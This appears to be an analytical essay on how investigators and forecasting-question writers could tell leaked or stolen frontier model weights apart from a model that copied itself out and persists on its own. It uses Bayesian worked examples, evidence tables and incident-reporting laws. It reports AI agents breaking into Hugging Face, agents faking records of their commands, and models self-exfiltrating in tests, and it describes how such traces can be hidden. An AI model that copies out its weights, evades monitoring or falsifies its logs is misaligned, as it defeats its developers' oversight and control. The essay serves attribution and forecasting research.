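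Investigators who first notice an agent through its online activity may not know where its model runs. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting a distinctive phrase in something the agent will read, then asking AI companies to search their logs for that phrase in a narrow period. A match identifies the customer's account. The method does not work for agents that run on their operator's own copy of a model, because no company has logs of them. If every major company searched and found nothing, that would be some evidence that the agent ran on its own copy of the weights, though the operator might have reworded the phrase before it reached the model.

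Chocron and colleagues consider the existing methods (platform records, financial trails and legal orders) sufficient for individual incidents. They worry that agents will cause too many incidents to handle this way, since each one takes a separate investigation across several organisations, as the July 2026 break-in did. A single unclaimed copy of a leading model would probably get a full investigation.

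The copy's behaviour offers weaker clues. Bollinger and colleagues asked three of their experts how to tell an AI system acting alone from people using one. All three doubted that timing would help, because software can imitate working hours. They thought the most reliable sign was what the system produced. For example, an AI system might disguise a whole program where a human attacker might disguise only one part. Other signs they mentioned were great skill used on a trivial target and an attack that used nothing bought on criminal markets.

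These signs may not separate the cases well. A thief who directs an AI agent would get the same thoroughness, and an insider would not need to buy a password. Another interviewee thought that telling agents from people by their technical traces would be "futile". The experts spoke before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so they had no confirmed case of an AI system attacking on its own to compare the signs against. That attack does seem to show great skill used for a small goal, since hundreds of agents broke into a company largely for clues about how a test was scored, but a single case cannot show how often the signs would be misleading.

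### Cutting off the suspected operator

The most direct test of autonomous persistence is to cut off the suspected operator and see whether the copy of the model keeps running. The hosting company could lock the customer's logins, block the addresses that send instructions and refuse further payments from the customer's card. If the copy then stops for lack of instructions or payment, it depended on the operator. If it opens an account elsewhere, pays for it and moves there, it probably didn't depend on the operator.

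The test takes time, because a copy on a prepaid server would keep running for a while in any case. The operator may also have another way in that the host missed, and hidden help would then explain the copy's survival.

Most hosts would quickly shut down a possibly dangerous system, but they could first save the contents of its disks and memory. Investigators could then run the copy in a closed network with simulated banks and hosting companies. That would show what the copy can do without help, but not whether anyone was helping the original system.

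The result would not show how the weights got out, since a stolen model could pass the test too.

### The evidence side by side

| Evidence | After a leak | After a theft | After a self-exfiltration | Who holds it, and for how long | How it can mislead or be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Matches the developer's model | The same | The same | The developer has the original; the copy lasts until someone wipes the server | Heavy retraining weakens the match |
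| Access to the weight files | Authorised account, used normally | Stolen login or signs of a break-in | Agent's account, or the login of the person it works for | Developer or partner, for as long as they choose to keep logs | Logging switched off; entries deleted; shared logins |
| Outbound transfer | Perhaps none, if a partner's copy leaked | Upload to an unfamiliar address | The same | Developer and its network supplier, for as long as they choose | A slow transfer hides in other traffic; a portable drive leaves no upload |
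| Session that began the copying | A person's commands | An intruder's commands, perhaps through an agent | An agent's commands, with no request from a person | Developer; some OpenClaw entries last an hour by default | Deleted instructions; hijacked sessions; altered transcripts |
| Payment and accounts | Often a real customer | False name, stolen card or front company | Stolen card, hacked account or the copy's earnings | Host and banks; payment records usually for years | Stolen identities; no bill if the operator owns the hardware |
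| Instructions from outside | Regular prompts from users | Regular prompts from the thief | None, unless a person takes over the copy | Host, until someone wipes the server | Encryption; a single early instruction; a hidden channel |
| Result of cutting off the operator | Stops, unless someone set it up to support itself | The same | Continues if it can get its own computing | Nobody, until someone runs the test | Prepaid servers; an operator with another way in |

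### A worked example

Suppose the developer's logs show that the copying began in an agent's session, and investigators find no trace of a human buyer or operator. Bayes' rule can combine the two findings. The odds of one explanation over the other after a piece of evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier that evidence is under the first explanation than under the second.

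Start with odds of 50 to 1 that people took the weights, by leak or theft. Suppose the log would show an agent's session after 80% of self-exfiltrations, because in the rest the agent used a person's login or the record is missing. Suppose it would also show one after 4% of human takings, because the thief had hijacked an agent or directed one. The log entry is then 20 times likelier under self-exfiltration. If investigators would find no trace of a human in 90% of self-exfiltrations and 30% of human takings, that finding is 3 times likelier under self-exfiltration. The odds for self-exfiltration become

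(1/50) × 20 × 3 = 60/50 = 1.2

and the probability is 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with counts of hypothetical cases. Out of 5,100 unexplained copies, people took 5,000 and the other 100 were self-exfiltrations. An agent's session appears in the logs for 200 of the 5,000 and 80 of the 100. Investigators find no human trace in 60 of those 200 and 72 of those 80. That leaves 132 cases with an agent's session and no human trace, and 72 of them are self-exfiltrations.

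The log entry alone would raise the probability of autonomous persistence only to about 29%, so it would still be more than twice as likely that a human took the model. News of an agent's session in the logs would probably produce headlines about an escaped AI anyway.

The result depends heavily on the starting odds:

| What changes | Probability of self-exfiltration |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% |
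| Starting odds of 3 to 1 for human taking | 95% |
| Starting odds of 200 to 1 | 23% |
| Log entry 5 times likelier instead of 20 | 23% |
| Absence of a human trace 1.5 times likelier instead of 3 | 38% |

The odds of 3 to 1 in favor of a leak come from a crude count. This kind of forecaster would know of two public leaks of a restricted model's weights, LLaMA and miqu, and no confirmed self-exfiltration. Adding one to each count, a common rule for small samples, gives 3 to 1. Odds of 50 to 1 require further assumptions, such as that many thefts never become public or that agents rarely try to copy themselves outside tests. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither is based on good data.

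Multiplying the two ratios also assumes the findings are independent, which they may not be. A thief careful enough to work through an agent's session would probably hide the payments too. If 60% of such thieves left no trace instead of 30%, the second ratio would fall to 1.5 and the probability to 38%.

### How much proof is enough

Civil courts in the United States and Britain generally decide whether a claim is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. The worked example barely meets that standard, so nearly half of all verdicts reached on similar evidence would be wrong.

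American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence in some civil cases and proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases. These standards have no official percentages, but 75% and 95% are reasonable stand-ins. If the odds start at 50 to 1 against self-exfiltration, the evidence as a whole would have to be 150 times more likely under self-exfiltration to reach 75%, and 950 times more likely to reach 95%. The two findings together are 60 times more likely under self-exfiltration. Investigators would need further evidence that is 2.5 times more likely to meet the lower standard, or about 16 times more likely to meet the higher one. An intact transcript in which the agent plans the copy, with matching operating-system records and no instruction from a person, might be enough for both.

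Evidence against self-exfiltration can be much more decisive than evidence for it. If the police find a message in which an employee offers the weights to a buyer, the case is close to settled. A copy's statement that it acted without human help can't settle the case in the same way, because a thief could have written it. A finding of self-exfiltration has to rest on technical records and on a search that finds no human responsible. Finding no one is weak evidence unless the search was thorough.

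### How investigators attribute cyberattacks

Cyberattack investigators have faced a similar problem for much longer. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* lists what they weigh: the victim, the apparent purpose, the attackers' methods, their tools, traces of identity and the servers they used. Most of these also apply to the unclaimed copy, but they were developed to distinguish between groups of people. An agent working through an employee's account uses the employee's tools and the company's servers, so those two signals would point to the employee.

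*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes several types of attribution. The last identifies the party ultimately responsible, which raises legal and political questions as well as factual ones. A court might hold a developer responsible for a model that copied itself out, even though nobody there directed it to. That ruling would not change the finding about how the weights left.

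*ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires US intelligence analysts to state how likely something is separately from how much confidence they have in the basis for that judgment. It defines "roughly even chance" as 45% to 55%, "likely" as 55% to 80% and "almost certain" as 95% to 99%. The worked example puts the probability of self-exfiltration at 54.5%. A civil court could find that self-exfiltration occurred on that figure, while an analyst would report a roughly even chance, probably with low confidence because the figure depends on one company's log. Analysts should also name developments that would change their judgment, which here would include a payment that leads to a buyer.

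The requirement to explain confidence followed intelligence estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. According to National Intelligence University, these included the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether intelligence reports properly expressed their uncertainties.

*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that states only occasionally cited technical evidence when they publicly blamed somebody for a cyber operation, and gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few instances. A resolver who waits for an official statement about the unclaimed copy may therefore get a conclusion with no stated likelihood.

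### Indicators and indications of loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has borrowed another method from military intelligence. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) separates indicators, which are behaviours that would be worrying if they occurred, from indications, which are documented evidence that they are occurring. One of its seven indicators is unauthorised resource acquisition, in which a system gets computing power, access or other resources that no one allowed it to have.

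An analyst watching for this indicator would look for a model on rented servers that nobody admits to renting. Finding one would not be enough to indicate autonomous persistence, because a thief could have rented the servers. Someone would also have to document that the model obtained them, using the custody and operation evidence described above.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count laboratory experiments as indications alongside real incidents. For example, they write that AI systems can copy their weights to external servers, a behaviour known from tests. Such findings are a reason to lower the starting odds of 50 to 1 for every future case. They do little to show what happened in a particular case, because the model would have the same test results whether it escaped or someone stole it.

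In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed that summer's incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at Level 2 on a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 means that researchers have seen the behaviour only in controlled settings, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. The institute also listed what was still missing from the companies' disclosures at that point, including the exact prompts. An investigator would need the prompts to judge whether a person had, perhaps carelessly, told a model to do what it did.

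The levels rise as incidents become more frequent, widespread and harmful. They do not measure how sure anyone is about a single incident, so a forecaster cannot convert a Level 2 rating into a probability that the copy on the eight servers got there by itself.

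## Wording a question that keeps the two apart

Whoever resolves a question about the eight unclaimed servers must rely on wording written before anyone found them. The wording "Will an AI model escape its developer's control?" leaves unclear whether a leak or a theft counts. A question's author can settle this in advance in at least four ways.

### Four designs

| Design | Sample headline |
|---|---|
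| Exclusion | Will a frontier model's weights leave its developer's control before 2030, not counting leaks and thefts by people? |
| Operation | Will an AI system keep itself running for 30 days without a human operator before 2030? |
| Linked pair | Will a private frontier model's weights leave its developer's control without permission before 2030? If so, did the model copy them out itself? |
| Panel | Will a panel of three named experts judge before 2030 that an AI model got out of its developer's control on its own? |

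The exclusion wording works best when it is publicly known that a person passed on the weights. The LLaMA torrent contained a download link that Meta had sent to an applicant, so a resolver could have excluded that case after reading a few news reports. The wording fails when a thief starts a stolen model and leaves it to run on its own. If the model then earns money and rents its own servers for years, the question still resolves No because a person took the weights, even though most readers of the headline would worry about exactly that outcome.

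A list of exclusions also has to be complete. "Leaks and thefts" does not cover weights that a developer publishes, so Meta's release of Llama 2 would have resolved the sample headline Yes. A question writer can add developers' own releases to the list, but the next omission may be harder to spot. If nobody knows how a copy got out, as with the eight servers, a literal resolver could answer Yes by elimination, without any evidence that the model did anything.

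The operation wording handles the absent thief correctly, because the answer becomes Yes once the stolen model has run for long enough on computing resources it obtained for itself. It also covers a worm built from an open-weight model. The resolver can use the hosting company's records and does not need the developer's logs, which may never be published.

A question that requires an escaped model to keep running for a long period would miss some escapes. If a coding agent copied its own weights out through a security flaw, but the developer found the transfer in its logs and nobody ever started the copy, the question would resolve No, even though the model had done something that no model is known to have done outside a test. The question would also resolve No if a hosting company shut down an escaped system after a week, so a forecaster could correctly predict the escape and still lose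 points because the company acted quickly.

The linked pair works for the miqu leak. The opening question would have resolved Yes when Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak, and the follow-up would have resolved No. For the eight servers, a provenance test could establish that the weights got out even if the cause remained unknown. But the pair would fail for Symantec's attack tool if its operators lost interest and it kept finding other people's models to do its planning. No weights would have moved, so the opening question would resolve No and the follow-up would never apply.

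Authors who use a linked pair have two more choices to make. They must say which case the follow-up covers if several models get out. If three do, and each has an independent 5% chance of having copied itself, the chance that at least one did is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Question writers also have to accept that the platform will annul the follow-up if no weights get out. With a 30% chance that weights get out, forecasters have a 70% chance of earning nothing for forecasting the follow-up, and some will skip it.

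A panel of experts is most useful for cases that the question's author did not foresee. If an agent pays an employee to upload its weights, for example, the panel can ask who began the plan and who controls the receiving server. But a panel cannot make a company hand over records. If a panel had been asked after the July 2026 break-in whether any of OpenAI's weights had left the company, it would have had three company accounts that don't mention the subject and an outside investigation that did not cover it.

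Forecasters also have to predict how the members will vote. If three members each have an independent 80% chance of being right, their majority is right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90%

of the time. In practice they would all read the same statement from the same developer, so if it misled one of them it would probably mislead the others, and the gain would be smaller.

| Event | Exclusion | Operation | Linked pair | Panel |
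|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak | No | No | Yes, then No | No |
| Thief starts the model and leaves; it then pays its own way | No | Yes | Yes, then No | Probably No |
| Agent copies out its weights; nobody starts the copy | Yes | No | Yes, then Yes | Probably Yes |
| Attack tool keeps going on other people's models | No | Yes | No; follow-up annulled | Probably No |
| Eight unclaimed servers | Perhaps Yes, by elimination | Unclear until someone cuts off the suspected operator | Yes, then unknown | Depends on the records the members can see |

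### What a merged question hides

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a frontier model's weights get out before 2030, and a 5% chance, if they do, that the model copied them out itself. The chance of an autonomous escape is then

0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5%

A question that counts every way a model could get out, including leaks and theft, would have a correct forecast of 30%. Someone who read that figure as the chance of an AI escaping by itself would overestimate that chance twentyfold.

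The merged forecast would also be a poor warning sign. If the chance of an autonomous escape doubled to 3% and the chance of a human leak or theft stayed at 28.5%, the merged forecast would rise only from 30% to 31.5%, a change many forecasters would round away.

Asking about autonomous escape separately removes this problem, but it leaves another if resolvers sometimes get the cause wrong. They might mistake a human theft for an escape because the thief worked through an agent's session, or because the headlines said "rogue AI". Suppose they mistake 10% of human cases for autonomous ones and catch 80% of the real autonomous ones. Out of 10,000 imagined futures, weights get out in 3,000:

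| | Resolver blames the model | Resolver blames people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model did it | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| People did it | 285 | 2,565 | 2,850 |
| Total | 405 | 2,595 | 3,000 |

The question resolves Yes in 405 futures, but in 285 of them, or 70%, people had taken the weights. This happens even though the resolvers get the cause right in 2,685 of the 3,000 cases, or 89.5%. Cases where people took the weights are so much more common than real escapes that even a modest error rate produces more false escapes than there are real ones.

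Forecasters who expect these errors should predict the verdict, so their best forecast is about 4%, although the true chance of an escape is 1.5%. Using that forecast to judge how AI models behave would be misleading even if every forecaster had predicted the verdict perfectly.

Catching more of the real cases barely reduces the share of Yes resolutions that are wrong. Even if resolvers caught all 150, 66% would still be wrong. A stricter standard of evidence helps much more. If it meant that resolvers caught only half of the real cases but mistook just 1% of the human cases for real ones, there would be 75 correct Yes resolutions and about 28 wrong ones, so about 28% would be wrong.

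These figures are all illustrative, and the 5% matters most. If models did the copying in 30% of the cases where weights got out, the original error rates would make only about 23% of Yes resolutions wrong. Strict wording is therefore most useful while autonomous escapes are rare, and question writers might reasonably relax it after several confirmed cases.

### Official reports as resolution sources

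A question writer could try to avoid unreliable headlines by naming an official report as the resolution source. Developers of the most advanced models already have reporting duties in California and the EU, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. The wording of these rules determines how much a resolver could learn from a report.

California's *SB 53*, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving models trained with more than 10^26 operations. One kind of incident is unauthorized access to the weights, or their modification or "exfiltration", if death or bodily injury results. Another is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The exfiltration clause does not specify who or what has to take the weights, so it covers both a spy who takes the weights and a model that exfiltrates itself. The definitions do not explain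 "loss of control". They use "theft" only for a crime that the model itself might commit, and they do not use "escape", although they list "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

A stolen model that hurt somebody would fall under the exfiltration clause, while a model that copied itself out and hurt somebody would probably fall under both clauses. The clause a developer cites would therefore be only a weak clue to the cause. A developer has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of the model, but does not have to explain how the weights got out.

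The requirement of death or injury excludes most of the events that matter here. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt because of the LLaMA leak, the miqu leak or the July 2026 break-in. A different clause, on models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, might have covered the OpenAI agents that faked the record of their commands. But it applies only if the behaviour also shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and a developer could easily argue that small experiments with false output did not show this.

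The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have been more useful to a resolver. The text on the New York State Senate's website listed theft, inadvertent release and "escape of the model weights" as safety incidents, along with a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". An incident had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it did not have to hurt anyone. But theft and escape were in the same clause, so a report that cited only that clause would not have shown which one had happened.

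Legislators then repealed and replaced this text. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026) says the replacement was enacted on 27 March 2026. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident as California's law does, including the requirement of death or injury, and no longer mentions "escape". A question writer who copied the categories from an article about the original bill would name a source that cannot exist. The legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the effective date as 1 January 2027 and contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with California's 15 days.

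The amended act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. A developer whose model had copied itself out could therefore file a report and still claim that someone had stolen the model.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The glossary of its safety and security chapter defines "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". This definition combines the two causes that a forecaster would want to separate.

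The code's definition also differs from ordinary usage in that access is enough, so an intruder who opened the files without copying them would have exfiltrated them. A leak may fall outside the definition, because a leaker has permission to hold the weights. Elsewhere, the code gives leakage and theft as examples of "model exfiltration" without mentioning the model's own actions. The EU AI Act's Recital 115 lists "accidental model leakage" separately from "model theft", but the passage is about protecting models and does not sort incidents by cause.

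The code defines "loss of control" as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is separate from exfiltration, so a stolen model that the thief can shut down would not meet the definition, even though the developer no longer can.

Signatories to the code must report much more detail than developers in either state. Within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration, they must submit an initial report, whether or not anybody was hurt. It must describe the chain of events as far as they know it. The final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must add a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that contributed to those outputs. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious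 incidents* (2025) describes a form, dated 4 November 2025, whose fields match the code's requirements.

| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights taken by a person or by the model | One clause for both, only with death or injury | The same | One term for both, with no injury needed |
| Loss of control | Separate clause, undefined, only with death or injury | The same | Separately defined risk |
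| First report due | 15 days | 72 hours | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Must the report explain the cause? | No | No | Yes, in the final report |
| What the public sees | Anonymised totals, annually from 2027 | Anonymised totals, annually from 2028 | The AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to the reports |

A final report under the EU code would probably show which case had occurred, but the resolver is unlikely to see it. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Their annual summaries must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, and a line such as "two incidents involving model weights" would not identify the models or the causes.

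The first reports would also arrive before investigations were finished. OpenAI concluded on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Under a five-day deadline, it would have had to report by 25 July, four days before its staff found another checkpoint of the research model still in use. Its technical report came out 37 days after the discovery. A question that resolves on the first official statement would therefore often resolve on incomplete evidence.

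Official reports still have some advantages. They are dated, and New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. If a developer, court or legislature published the developer's full report, a resolver should give it more weight than a press release. But the lack of a public report is almost no evidence that nothing happened, because most incidents involving weights would not have to be reported in either state.

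### Whether the distinction matters

People who have to deal with the consequences might see little point in separating stolen models from models that escape and persist on their own. A dangerous model on a stranger's server is outside its developer's control however it got there. A cyberattack does its victim the same harm whether a thief copied the attacking model or the model copied itself. Either way, the hosting company has to find the copy and shut it down. A stolen model that its thief has abandoned and a self-exfiltrated model that earns the money for its own server may even be running the same software in the same way. On this view, forecasters should estimate the chance that a model gets out and not try to predict how.

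The objection is right for some purposes. A government planning how many staff it needs to track down stray models should use the merged figure of 30%, because it will have to respond to all of those cases. Anyone who cares mainly about harm could ask how much damage unauthorised copies will do, without specifying how the copies came about.

But the two kinds of event are evidence about different things. A theft is evidence about a company's security, while a self-exfiltration is evidence about how a model behaves. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain model tends to copy itself out when it gets the opportunity. Suppose too that a model with this tendency would be caught doing it in 10% of years, and one without it in 0.1%, perhaps through a misunderstood instruction. One confirmed self-exfiltration would multiply the odds by 100:

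(5/95) × 100 ≈ 5.3

which is a probability of about 84%. If a spy had stolen the same weights, the estimate would stay at about 5%, because the spy would have been equally likely to succeed whether or not the model had the tendency.

Whether a model was stolen or copied itself out affects what people should do next. After a theft, a company can change its passwords, restrict staff access and carry on selling the model. After a self-exfiltration, the copies still running on the company's own computers are also a problem, because they have the same weights and presumably the same tendency to escape. Some may be running inside customers' networks with permission to use tools. Other developers that train their models in a similar way would have reason to check theirs.

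Self-exfiltration is some evidence of poor security, because an agent that uploads its own weights has got past its developer's controls. But a theft is almost no evidence about the model's behaviour. Thefts and leaks are also likely to be much more common, so a forecast that merges them with self-exfiltration is mostly a forecast about security.

Who runs the copy also matters, since arresting a thief stops only a copy that depends on the thief. A question writer who wants to know whether a copy can keep running without the thief needs to ask who operates it, because how the copy got out doesn't settle that.

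### A sample wording

The sample below combines the linked pair with the operation wording because each covers a case that the other misses. A named panel applies the criteria, following written rules for the foreseeable mixed cases and using its own judgment for the rest.

It sets a 90% standard because of the base rates. If the panel's probabilities are accurate, no more than one in ten Yes answers on the cause will be wrong. This standard will leave more cases without a verdict, so the text makes "Not established" an answer that forecasters can predict. Counting those cases as Yes would treat every unexplained case as an escape, while counting them as No would reward developers for withholding information and lower the forecast as companies became more secretive.

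Under the same standard, a panel that starts from a 5% chance that the model did it is already 95% sure that people did, and could answer No to every unexplained case without examining it. The question text therefore requires evidence from the case itself before the panel can give either answer.

The extra year for late evidence allows time for investigations like OpenAI's and for the EU's final reports. It would be too short for a theft that a court uncovers five years later, but forecasters need their scores at some point.

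Three questions covering 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029 can separate leaked or stolen models from autonomous persistence. The first is whether the weights of a private frontier model will leave its developer's control without permission. The second is whether, if so, a model copied out its own weights in at least one of those cases. The third is whether an AI system will keep itself running outside its developer's control for 30 days in a row without a human operator. A frontier model here is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and it is private if its weights are unpublished. The third question covers general-purpose models of any size, including those with published weights, so it can resolve Yes without a leak or theft. A model copies out its own weights only if it acts as an agent and no human directed it to copy them out, so a person who uses an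 agent to take weights commits a theft. If a person steals a model, starts it and leaves, the second question treats this as a theft, but the third can still resolve Yes. An operator is anyone who deliberately supplies the system with instructions, money or computing, which excludes a company that unknowingly rents it a server at the usual price. A three-person panel independent of AI developers resolves the first question Yes if it thinks Yes more likely than not. It must be at least 90% sure to answer Yes or No to the second, with evidence from the particular cases, such as access logs, rather than a general belief that people cause most such cases. A Yes to the third also requires 90% confidence, and either the system obtained new computing after its suspected operator was cut off or records for all 30 days show that it had no operator. If weights left but the evidence does not meet the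 standard for the second question, it resolves "Not established", as does the third if a system ran for 30 days but the panel cannot tell whether it had an operator.
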